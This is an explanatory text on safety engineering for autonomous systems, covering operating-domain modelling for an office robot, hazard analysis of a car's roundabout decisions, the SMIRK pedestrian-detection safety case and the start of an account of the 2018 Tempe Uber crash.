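These boundaries vary even within York's own guidance. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* follows the definition from SAE, an engineering standards body, and includes restrictions on the environment and time of day in the ODD. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, a self-driving car's operating environment is the City of York inside the outer ring road, and limits on weather and time of day belong to the scenarios. Osborne and Hawkins include weather and working hours in the ODM. Any of these arrangements could work, as long as everyone on a project uses the same one.

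They chose a new name, but their idea of the domain is close to Khastgir's. Khastgir, who also criticizes the confusion, defines an ODD as the environment that engineers designed a system for and in which it can operate safely. McDermid and colleagues give a more practical reason for the new name, which is that York wanted a term for every kind of autonomous system and people associate "ODD" with cars.

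### The first round: little more than a floor plan

Osborne and Hawkins took the spiral from Boehm's model of software development and drew each round as a circle with four quadrants:

1. The team makes design decisions.
2. They bring the context of safe operation up to date.
3. They analyse it for hazards.
4. They write or revise the safety requirements, and define restrictions for degraded operation.

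A new design decision, such as the choice of a sensor, starts another round. If one of the three parts of the context changes, the team has to reassess the other two.

At the start of the first round, the parcel robot was only a concept, so the team described its capabilities in general terms. It would sense its surroundings, understand them by classifying objects and locating itself, decide where to go, and act by changing speed and direction. The operating scenarios came from the robot's normal uses and the exceptions to them. The ODM contained little more than a floor plan, with rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. Stairways and toilets were out of bounds, and the robots would run for part of a normal working day.

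Even so, the scenarios soon became complicated. Osborne and Hawkins list twelve things that may happen while the robot follows a planned path. For instance, the light may become too dim or too bright, there may be a blind corner, the battery may run out, or the robot may get stuck between objects, as the simulated robot did in Hodge and colleagues' experiment. These can occur alone or together, which in theory makes 4,096 cases, including the one in which none of them happens. The team drew the scenarios as activity diagrams, a kind of flow chart, because the written versions were hard to maintain.

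For the hazard analysis, they first examined the robot's decisions, as Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid proposed in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), and then did a more detailed HAZOP. HAZOP guide words need some interpretation when the system perceives things. In the current version of SACE, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy suggests that "more" can mean that a robot detects two objects where there is one, "other than" that it mistakes an object for something else, and "part of" that it detects only part of an object. For example, "part of" could mean that the robot detects the column under an office chair's seat but not the feet that stick out near the floor.

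The first requirements were for the robot to keep a minimum distance from objects and, to do so, to detect moving objects within a set distance. It also had to detect certain static objects that available sensors might miss.

Osborne and Hawkins give no values for these distances. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) explain how to calculate one for a warehouse vehicle. They use the same calculation as for the child in the café, and assume that the vehicle and the moving object approach each other at top speed.

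A blind corner shows why the calculation needs all three parts of the context. In this invented example, the parcel robot travels at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 1 m and 1.5 seconds to stop, and the person covers 2.25 m in that time, so the robot must detect the person from 3.25 m away. If the corner hides the person until they are 1.5 m apart, even a perfect camera could not detect the person sooner, so the robot has to slow to about 0.3 m/s before it reaches the corner. The braking figure comes from the robot's capabilities, the corner from the ODM and the route from the scenario.

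At this stage the robot did not have to recognise what it detected, because a robot that keeps its distance from everything does not need to tell a person from a filing cabinet. Osborne and Hawkins would add a requirement to classify objects only if an analysis of the whole context showed that one was needed.

### The second round: a box, a chair and a transparent container

In the second round the team chose the robot's sensors, operating system and detection software, and replaced the general description of its capabilities with a specific one. They also added the light's brightness, angle and colour temperature to the ODM, using values from the building's detailed design. The ODM now included three objects that the first round had shown to be difficult for the chosen sensors in some conditions: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container.

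Laser light can pass through transparent material, and a LiDAR that scans at one height can miss chair feet below that height, which explains two of these difficulties. Osborne and Hawkins do not explain why the cardboard box was difficult. It is solid and opaque, though an ordinary camera would not pick it up in the dark.

The team tested the sensors in a laboratory under different levels, colour temperatures and angles of light, and in darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in all lighting conditions. In darkness, the robot needed both its LiDAR and its "point cloud", a set of measured points in space from which software can work out objects' shapes. Osborne and Hawkins call this pair the minimum equipment list, a term from aviation for a list that governs which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The pair became a safety requirement for detecting static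 objects in the dark.

Deriving this requirement took knowledge of both the building and the robot. The transparent container and the darkness came from the building, but they became a problem only because of the sensors the team had chosen.

The evidence for the requirement is limited. Osborne and Hawkins summarise the results without giving detection rates, distances or the number of trials. Even if the two sensors together detected the container in all of 30 trials, they might still miss it one time in ten, by the statistical rule used for the test hours in Bristol. Success with three objects is also weak evidence that the sensors would detect a fourth.

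Other robots have had trouble with ordinary objects too. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports on safety tests of service robots in Germany. In a park-cleaning test, visual detection failed on the leg of a charcoal grill. A Pepper robot tested for work in a public library detected the objects in most cases. Its camera had no safety rating, so the researchers regarded its bumper as critical, but a bumper works only on contact, after the robot has failed to keep its distance.

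York's use of sensor tests to fill in the ODM also conflicts with a common rule in systems engineering. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) recommends that engineers analyse a problem without referring to any particular technology, which helps them avoid describing only what their preferred sensor can detect. York's first round nearly follows this rule, but from the second round onwards the ODM is fitted to one set of sensors. If the supplier replaces the LiDAR with another model, the cardboard box may become easy to detect and a black curtain difficult, and the team will have to choose their test objects again.

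The tests also showed which combinations of faults and lighting would take the robot outside its ODM. The robot therefore needed a way to monitor the health of its equipment, and the decision to acquire one started the third round.

### Eleven lux: the reduced operating domain

A driver who runs into fog can slow down or pull over but, as Koopman and Widen (2024) point out, a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its operating limits itself. Osborne and Hawkins accept that a robot will sometimes leave its ODM, because lamps fail and sensors break. It may then be unsafe at once or able to carry on with restrictions. For the second case, they define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the degraded robot may still operate safely. Colwell and colleagues had proposed the idea for faults in automated vehicles, and Osborne and Hawkins extend it to changes in the surroundings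 and to faults and changes that occur together.

The restriction is often a speed limit. Suppose the robot detects a transparent container from 1.5 m in normal light but only from 0.5 m in near-darkness. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, it can stop in time from 1.3 m/s in normal light and from 0.6 m/s in near-darkness, so the reduced domain needs a limit of 0.6 m/s. Engineers can also remove some of the system's capabilities, with or without a speed limit.

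In Osborne and Hawkins's example, the boundary lies at 11 lux. This is very dim, since office lighting usually provides several hundred lux.

| Light level | Infrared camera works | Infrared camera has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 11 lux | Inside the ODM | Not covered by the example |
| 11 lux or less | Reduced operating domain | Potentially unsafe: the robot is "effectively blind" |

A cautious team would probably restrict the robot in the top right-hand case too, because a power cut after dark would immediately make it unsafe.

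The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the health of the infrared camera and the state of the lamps that light its path. A light meter alone is not enough, because on a sunny afternoon it gives a high reading even if every lamp is broken, so the robot gets no warning that the path will be dark at dusk.

Osborne and Hawkins call the lamps in the example "streetlights", although the robot works indoors. They also call the robot blind when its infrared camera fails in the dark, although a LiDAR needs no light. Perhaps the infrared camera produces the point cloud, in which case the robot would have lost half of its minimum equipment, but they do not say so.

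The advice on what to monitor is more carefully argued. Rain can obscure a lens or make the ground slippery, and engineers should monitor these effects rather than the rain itself, because the effects endanger people. A lens check also catches mud and dust. The effects are easier to monitor too, since reliable devices can detect a covered sensor or a loss of friction. Nobody can forecast rain for an exact spot, and once it has started it may be too late to react.

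When engineers cannot measure a boundary directly, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy lets them use a substitute. In its example, a car's ODM sets a maximum rainfall intensity, and the car relies on the rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the maximum, so the car detects that it is nearing the boundary. The rain sensor would not help with a dusty lens in dry weather.

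Osborne and Hawkins imagine fast-moving clouds that repeatedly push the light above and below 11 lux. With a single threshold at that value, the robot would keep slowing down and speeding up. The remedy is hysteresis, where the robot enters the reduced domain at one light level and leaves it at another. In the invented readings below, the second rule lets the robot return to full speed only at 15 lux.

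| Light in lux | 14 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 11 | Full | Slow | Full | Slow | Full | Slow | Full | Full |
| Slow at 11, full at 15 | Full | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Full |

The robot changes speed six times under the first rule and twice under the second. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends erring on the side of recognising the boundary early, because sensors have errors and delays and deteriorate with age. It also recommends that engineers examine what happens as a system approaches and crosses the boundary in both directions. In each case, they check whether the system could recognise the boundary at the wrong time, recognise one that is not there, miss a real one, or keep its last judgement for too long or too short a time.

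Osborne and Hawkins add a second layer of monitoring. When the robot orders itself to slow down, it must check that it has done so, and the engineers must decide what happens if it has not. Osborne and Hawkins do not work out this emergency response in detail, requiring only that it leave the robot where it presents the lowest risk, for example where it is least in the way.

### Starting sparse or listing everything

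Osborne and Hawkins considered starting with a list that classified every conceivable object by features such as size, colour and texture, and people by age, body type, clothing and headgear. They rejected this because each entry tends to become a requirement to detect and classify that thing. Developers may then build a more elaborate robot than the job needs. They may also fit the detection software too closely to its training data, so that it performs badly on anything new.

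For moisture, the team instead begins with only the word "moisture" in the ODM. Water might make the robot's wheels slip or obscure a camera, or it might not matter at all. The team can't tell until they know the robot's tasks, tyres and cameras, so they wait until then to add anything about rain or spillages.

Waiting can save a lot of testing. Suppose the team tests each object under every combination of four light levels, three angles and three colour temperatures. Three difficult objects would need 108 tests per sensor, while the 70 or so entries on the Bristol student's care-home list would need about 2,500.

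A broad entry may hide an important difference. "Dynamic object" covers a child, but the phrase doesn't prompt an analyst to think of one. In the SACE guidance, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy notes that a robot in a building might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area it wants separate entries for children and adults. A robot that always keeps its distance can treat the two alike. It may not be able to keep its distance at a blind corner, so the team needs to know who might be there before deciding how heavy and how fast the robot may be.

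In their warehouse study, Proma and colleagues reduce the ODM to four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether there is a static obstacle, a human or another robot. This gives 16 situations. They use tests to estimate how often one situation turns into another or ends in a failure, then calculate the risk from each starting situation. In their example, the probability of failure at each step is 1% when nothing is nearby and 7% when a human is present. The model counts both a cardboard box and a transparent container as a "static obstacle", so it is too coarse to show that one is harder to detect than the other. Separate entries for York's three objects and for light and dark would give 64 situations. Proma and colleagues also leave out any situation that did not occur in their tests, and acknowledge that this may remove rare but dangerous ones.

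York's spiral can miss requirements in a similar way because design decisions drive it. The team looked for objects that were difficult for the chosen sensors, so a sensor weakness they didn't know about would not have led them to list an object. The first ODM also came largely from the floor plan and the robot's intended uses, which are poor sources of non-mission interactions. Engineers following SACE are meant to include these interactions, and the team could easily have added a short session with the Bristol guide words to the first round to look for them.

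A building can also change while the robot's design stays the same. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) deals with this by requiring a "target operating domain", which describes the conditions where the vehicle will work, alongside the ODD, which describes what the designers intended. For the parcel robot, a new glass partition would appear in the target operating domain but not in the ODD, so comparing the two would reveal the change.

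A sparse description is less risky if the robot is allowed to do little. Guidance from the University of York for highly automated driving recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that developers can handle with high confidence, and widening the ODD as continuous validation increases their confidence. The parcel robot was meant to reach people anywhere in the building and work in all light levels, so its first model covered a fairly wide domain in very little detail. The team could have started with one well-lit corridor and added others as the model became more detailed.

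### From one robot to general guidance

Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have demonstrated the spiral on only one application and need more rounds before they can be confident that it works throughout a system's life. They build the models by hand. The method also depends on being integrated with established safety engineering practice, and this has not happened yet. They did not compare their results with those of a team that listed everything first, so their case for a sparse start rests on argument and one example.

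Other researchers are working on the manual part. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write ODDs in a formal language so that assessors can examine them more rigorously. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the conditions from data. This would save engineers work, but data from past operation are as likely as Proma and colleagues' tests to lack rare events. A standard for specifying an ODD, ISO 34503, has existed since 2023, but it applies to road vehicles.

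Hawkins and Osborne also helped write SACE, which turns the approach into a general eight-stage process. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to an office robot.

| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the capabilities, ODM and scenarios | Record which walls are translucent |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of scenario, surroundings and decision that can lead to harm | The robot keeps its speed with an object in its path |
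| 3. Safe operating concept | Write requirements for the whole system and define reduced operating domains | Minimum separation; a lower speed in dim light |
| 4. Safety requirements | Break these down for each level of the design | A detection distance for the sensing sub-system |
| 5. Design | Justify the design decisions | Two different types of sensor |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself brings in | The chosen detector misses translucent walls |
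| 7. Operation outside the context | Make sure that the system recognises the boundary and stays safe beyond it | The light falls to 11 lux |
| 8. Verification | Show by tests or mathematical proof that the system meets the requirements | Trials with different objects and lighting |

The result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Version 1.1 of SACE appeared in July 2026, four years after the first version, and mainly changes the verification stage. The process is still iterative, because work at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. For instance, if they find at stage 6 that a sensor misses translucent walls, they may add another sensor, and must then check whether the change introduces new failures. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy still refers to planned case studies and future experiments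 for fuller examples.

SACE starts from a concept for the system and an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe", which engineers have to get elsewhere because the guidance does not address law or ethics. It covers requirements down to the level of sub-systems and leaves individual components to other guidance, such as York's AMLAS for machine learning. It applies to one autonomous system at a time, so it includes a parcel robot's encounter with another robot but not the extra risks of a fleet that works together.

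The work SACE describes takes place before deployment. If the landlord installs a glass partition a year later, the people who run the robots have to notice that the ODM is out of date.

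## A car among cyclists and pedestrians: from a decision to a detector requirement

Engineers following York's SACE guidance look for hazards mainly in the decisions that a system makes. One example is a driverless car at a British roundabout, where traffic circulates clockwise and entering traffic gives way to the right. The car must decide whether to enter or wait when a cyclist may be coming. From this decision, engineers can derive, step by step, a requirement for the software that recognises people in camera images.

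### Eight combinations at a roundabout

Like the parcel robot, the car senses its surroundings, understands them, decides what to do and acts. Understanding means establishing facts, such as whether there is a cyclist on the roundabout, and deciding means choosing whether to enter or wait. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, and gives an autonomous medical device as another example. The device's classification of a patient's vital signs is understanding, but leaving the dose unchanged is a decision, which can harm a patient who needed more.

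While people made such decisions, safety engineers dealt with unsafe ones mostly through training, procedures and supervision. Osborne and colleagues developed Decision Safety Analysis for systems that work without human oversight. It has five steps:

1. Find the features of the surroundings that bear on the decision. A cyclist to the car's right does, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 m behind the car does not.
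2. Mark the points where the system has to decide, and list its options. These can vary only what the system controls, which is its speed and direction.
3. Combine each option with what is really there and with what the software has registered.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination.
5. Write requirements that prevent the harmful outcomes or make them less severe.

For one cyclist and two options, the third step gives eight combinations. The York researchers work out some of them, and the rest follow by the same reasoning.

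| Row | Cyclist there? | Cyclist registered? | Car | Hazardous? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Enters | Yes | The car may hit the cyclist |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Waits | No | The cyclist passes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Enters | Yes | The car may hit the cyclist |
| 4 | Yes | No | Waits | No | The cyclist passes, by luck |
| 5 | No | Yes | Enters | No | The car joins the roundabout, by luck |
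| 6 | No | Yes | Waits | Yes | A driver behind may run into the car |
| 7 | No | No | Enters | No | The car joins the roundabout |
| 8 | No | No | Waits | Yes | A driver behind may run into the car |

In rows 6 and 8, the car stops needlessly. A driver behind who can see that the roundabout is empty expects the car to go, and may run into it when it brakes. Such a collision is less severe than hitting a cyclist, but if engineers left needless stops off the list, a car that never enters a roundabout could meet all the remaining requirements.

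In rows 4 and 5 the software makes two mistakes and nobody gets hurt. A test that counts only collisions would pass the car in both.

### The form of a hazardous scenario

SACE describes a hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision. The roundabout has two such scenarios.

| Operating scenario | State of the surroundings | Decision |
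|---|---|---|
| The car approaches a roundabout | A cyclist is on it, to the car's right | The car enters |
| The car approaches a roundabout | No cyclist is on it | The car stops and waits |

This form omits the belief state, York's term for what the software has registered, so the four hazardous rows become two scenarios. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy leaves it out because a belief state is only a hypothesised cause of a failure. The cyclist in row 1 is in the same danger as the cyclist in row 3. Harm can also occur when the belief is true. In one of the centre's examples, an insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but does not change the infusion rate. Naming the belief would also tie the hazard to causes that the analysts had already thought of. A car can, for example, roll onto a roundabout because its brakes do not hold, whatever its software has registered.

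The shorter form also saves work. With n true-or-false facts and k options, there are k × 4ⁿ combinations if analysts include a belief about each fact, and k × 2ⁿ if they do not. If they consider a car behind and ice on the road as well as the cyclist, the roundabout has 128 combinations with beliefs and 16 without.

Beliefs also matter when engineers look for remedies. Row 1 requires a change to the software that makes decisions, and row 3 requires better detection of cyclists. Some remedies lie outside the system. For York's parcel robot, Osborne and colleagues wrote one requirement for the robot to slow to 0.25 m/s before a blind corner, and another for the building's management system to enforce lower speeds near such corners. The second requirement doesn't help when someone leans a bag against a desk and creates a temporary blind corner, so the robot also has to detect that its camera's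 view is shorter than usual at that spot.

### Facts that are more than true or false

"Present" covers a cyclist 60 m away as well as one 6 m away, although only the nearer one makes it dangerous to enter. The software may also register the cyclist but get the speed wrong. Suppose a car needs 3.7 seconds to clear the path of a cyclist 30 m away. At 5 m/s, the cyclist covers about 18 m in that time, so the car can enter. At 10 m/s, the cyclist covers 37 m and reaches the car before it is clear. If the software records 5 m/s when the cyclist is travelling at 10 m/s, the case falls into row 1, together with cars that registered a cyclist correctly and entered anyway. Engineers who read only the table would look for the fault in the decision rather than in the speed estimate.

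The list of options is just as rough. A car can also creep forward, or start to enter and then stop across the cyclist's path. Osborne and colleagues treat entering at different speeds as one option and leave series of decisions for later work.

Designers can list a system's decisions only if they know where the system will make them. They know this if the car's planner picks from a list of manoeuvres. But a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking has no identifiable point at which it detects the cyclist or decides to enter. The three-part form still works for a car with such a network, because anyone at the roadside can see whether the car enters.

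Judging the outcomes takes discretion too. In their table for the parcel robot, Osborne and colleagues rate stopping in front of an object near a blind corner as safe but inefficient. In a similar table in SACE, stopping and waiting is rated as a possible obstruction hazard, which makes sense if the robot blocks an escape route. The parcel robot's table should have 16 rows, for four options and four combinations of fact and belief, but the printed extract has 14. It omits the two cases in which the robot correctly registers no blind corner and still takes a detour or stops. The stopping case is the counterpart of row 8.

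Osborne and colleagues compared their method with a full HAZOP of the same task. The method produced 32 requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. It also identified the points in the task that deserved a closer look, so the team could limit a follow-up HAZOP to those. The full HAZOP ran to 834 lines and added no requirement for the robots. This is good evidence that the method saves effort, but weaker evidence that it is complete, because both analyses used the same diagrams of the robot's task and neither could find an encounter that the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete domain model, and they claim nothing beyond one robot system in a controllable building.

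### A requirement for the whole car

SACE collects its answers to the hazardous scenarios in a "safe operating concept", which contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements on the behaviour of the whole system, and any reduced operating domains.

The definition is hard to agree on. The UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Another proposal is to judge the car scenario by scenario, which should spread the risk more fairly than an overall average does. For example, a car could be safer than the average driver on motorways but more dangerous to cyclists at roundabouts.

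For the wording of the requirements, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy suggests five sentence templates. The examples on the right are invented.

| When it applies | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The [system] shall … | The car shall travel clockwise around the roundabout |
| After an event | When [event], the [system] shall … | When the car passes the last exit before its own, the car shall signal left |
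| After an unwanted event | If [event], then the [system] shall … | If the car breaks down on the roundabout, then the car shall switch on its hazard lights |
| During a state | While [state], the [system] shall … | While a cyclist is within 26 m of the crossing point, the car shall not enter |
| With an optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall … | Where the car has a trailer, the car shall allow 32 m instead of 26 m |

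The crossing point is where the car's path meets the cyclist's. To get the 26 m, suppose the car starts from a standstill, reacts in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to travel 10 m before its rear clears the cyclist's path. Travelling the 10 m takes √(2 × 10 / 2) ≈ 3.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds with the reaction time. A cyclist at 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h, covers 26 m in that time. A trailer that adds 6 m to the car's length increases the distance to 32 m.

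The requirement now specifies a distance, where the table had only "present", but it holds only if no cyclist rides faster than 7 m/s, the entry is not too steep or slippery for the car to accelerate at 2 m/s², and no hedge hides the last 26 m. The developers have to validate such environment assumptions and record them in the safety case.

The requirement, like the hazardous scenario, should mention the cyclist but not the car's belief about the cyclist. If it said "When the car detects a cyclist within 26 m, the car shall wait", a car with no sensors would comply, because it never detects anybody. So would the car in row 3, which fails to register the cyclist and enters. The requirement should also leave out the brakes and the camera, because under SACE, requirements at this level should concern only behaviour visible from outside the car.

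A separate requirement rules out needless stops: "While nobody on the roundabout has priority over the car, the car shall not stop at the entry." Together, the two requirements oblige the car to wait at the entry if and only if someone on the roundabout has priority over it.

### Down through the design

Engineers next divide the requirement among the car's parts. SACE calls each level of detail a tier, and its example is a car with subsystems for sensing, control and actuation (the motor, brakes and steering). Control contains perception, decision and planning, and perception contains detection. The invented breakdown below divides the 0.5-second reaction time among the parts.

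| Tier | Part | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole car | Does not enter while a cyclist is within 26 m |
| 1 | Sensing | Covers the circulating road out to 26 m |
| 1 | Control | Permits entry only on the basis of images less than 0.4 s old |
| 1 | Actuation | Responds within 0.1 s, then moves the car 10 m in 3.2 s |
| 2 | Perception | Reports every cyclist within 26 m in 0.3 s |
| 3 | Detection | Identifies every cyclist in an image in 0.2 s |

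Under SACE, engineers must link each requirement to the one above it and explain why the higher requirement is met if the parts meet the lower ones. They may have to do this several times. For example, if the supplier's camera covers only 20 m, the car can enter the roundabout safely only when cyclists ride at 5.5 m/s or less. The engineers then have to add a sensor or keep the car away from roundabouts where cyclists ride faster, and rewrite the requirements to match.

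The word "every" in the last row is the hardest to satisfy, because a detector trained on examples will miss some cyclists. Engineers therefore have to replace "every" with a rate and state the conditions in which that rate applies. They can use AMLAS, York's machine-learning guidance, for this step.

### SMIRK: emergency braking for one pedestrian

AMLAS has six stages: component scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers who follow it produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole process to SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its detector is several years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how detectors perform today. The requirements are still worth tracing because the team published all of them, from those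 on the car's behaviour down to those on the training images.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection. Borg and colleagues call this check a safety cage. If the detection passes this check and some simple rules, such as one that excludes pedestrians in mid-air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

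The team limited the domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a hazard workshop, the team found two ways SMIRK could violate it, which match the two hazardous scenarios at the roundabout. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. In van Lamsweerde's terms, braking is then an expectation on the driver. The team would have to rate the hazard again for a driverless car.

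The team then translated both halves of the requirement for the machine-learning component. The "if" half became a requirement to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and the "only if" half became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The second translation changes the meaning, because an unfamiliar image may show a real pedestrian unlike any in the training data.

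Six performance requirements followed, with numbers for detection, false alarms, position and speed. Under four robustness requirements, the component must work throughout the domain and identify pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose. The requirements therefore don't cover someone who has fallen onto the road. The team added size and appearance only after colleagues formally inspected the document.

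There are also 20 requirements on the data, in four groups:

- Relevant: for example, images show the road from the car's camera position, with no more than one pedestrian.
- Complete: pedestrians appear at distances from 10 to 100 m, from all angles, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h.
- Balanced: the data represent both sexes and different ages fairly.
- Accurate: the box that marks a pedestrian is no more than 10% too large in any dimension.

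One completeness requirement is that the data include every type of pedestrian in the domain. The team took these types from the simulator's catalogue, which offered six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The data therefore meet this requirement by definition, even though they include nobody in a wheelchair.

### The construction worker

The developers trained SMIRK on three of the eight figures, two men and a woman. A separate group of engineers ran the final verification with a businesswoman, the boy and the construction worker, all new to SMIRK. The results cover more than 200,000 images.

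| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the two remaining performance requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it took at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100.

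The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, and the cage reduced them. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. However, it had two or more misses in 2.3% of the five-image sequences, which is within the 3% limit the team tested against but above the 1% limit in the requirement. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

SMIRK's cage also discarded 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian within 50 m of the car. The pedestrian was the businesswoman in 13 of these images, the boy in 203 and the construction worker in 2,546.

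Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, and show that SMIRK stays within the limits for them. SMIRK does worse with the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, so the worker should appear in about 30,000 of the images within 50 m. By that estimate, SMIRK misses him in 8% to 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. The average for all three figures is only 3.2%, so a requirement that applied the limit to each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem.

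The designers added a rule that an object remains an anomaly once the cage has rejected it. If the cage wrongly rejects a person because of one bad image, SMIRK may therefore not brake for that person at all. This did not happen in the driving tests, where SMIRK braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker.

### Two collisions in tests that SMIRK passed

The driving tests varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. The team chose values that give 2,430 combinations and ran 25 of them, selected so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, and avoided a collision in 23. It also ignored every cube, cone and other shape in 13 further scenarios.

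In one of the two collisions, a woman 20 m ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car hit her at 3.1 m/s. SMIRK passed both tests because the requirement is to begin braking when a collision is imminent.

The simulated brakes must have been weaker than the dry-road deceleration of 7 m/s² used for the stopping distances at the start, or slow to take effect. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the first car to about 6 m/s and stopped the second in under 9 m, so detection speed cannot explain these results. The brakes came with the simulator, and the safety case covers only the machine-learning component. Because even a perfect detector cannot make up for late braking, SMIRK needs a separate requirement for actuation, like the one in the roundabout breakdown.

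### Where the numbers come from

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. They adapted most of the other requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection. For the four-second threshold, they also calculated braking distances at different speeds. None of the detection rates comes from a calculation of how many pedestrians a car may miss before the risk becomes unacceptable.

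This is a general problem. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the research on such requirements and found that neither SACE nor AMLAS explains in detail how to write them, how to judge whether they are good enough, or how to trace them back to the requirements on the whole system. Hawkins himself helped to write SACE.

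Part of the difficulty is that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. Engineers convey the meaning through labelled examples, but people label inconsistently. In one experiment the survey cites, people sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Some researchers therefore propose partial specifications, such as a wireframe of how a human body can move, which rule out some errors.

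Other proposals would have helped SMIRK's developers. One is to compile the concepts that matter in a domain from independent texts and compare them with the dataset. This might have shown that the simulator's catalogue has no wheelchair user. Another is to use human drivers as the benchmark, so that the detector must recognise an object in any distorted image where a person still can. This at least gives a reason for a particular limit on distortion, though it assumes that human eyesight is good enough.

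Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions for tracing requirements. They recommend satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. SMIRK's detection rate shows what such an argument could add. At 70 km/h, the car reaches the four-second threshold 78 m before a stationary pedestrian. It needs 27 m to stop once its brakes take effect, which leaves the detector 51 m, or 2.6 seconds, to find the pedestrian. At ten images a second, the detector has 26 attempts and needs to succeed only once.

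The detector's misses are correlated, because a person in unfamiliar clothes looks unfamiliar in every image. If the misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all images would fail only once in 67 million such encounters. The requirement should therefore limit how long the system may miss the same person, which a rate averaged over all images does not measure. A car at 70 km/h cannot stop for a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead, however good its detector is, so the requirement has to limit the car's speed wherever somebody might step out that close.

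## The Tempe test-car death of 2018: a requirement that was never written

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

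### Less than six seconds

The car was travelling at 71 km/h in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking across the road from the left, where it widens for two turning lanes. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
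| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still and along the left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
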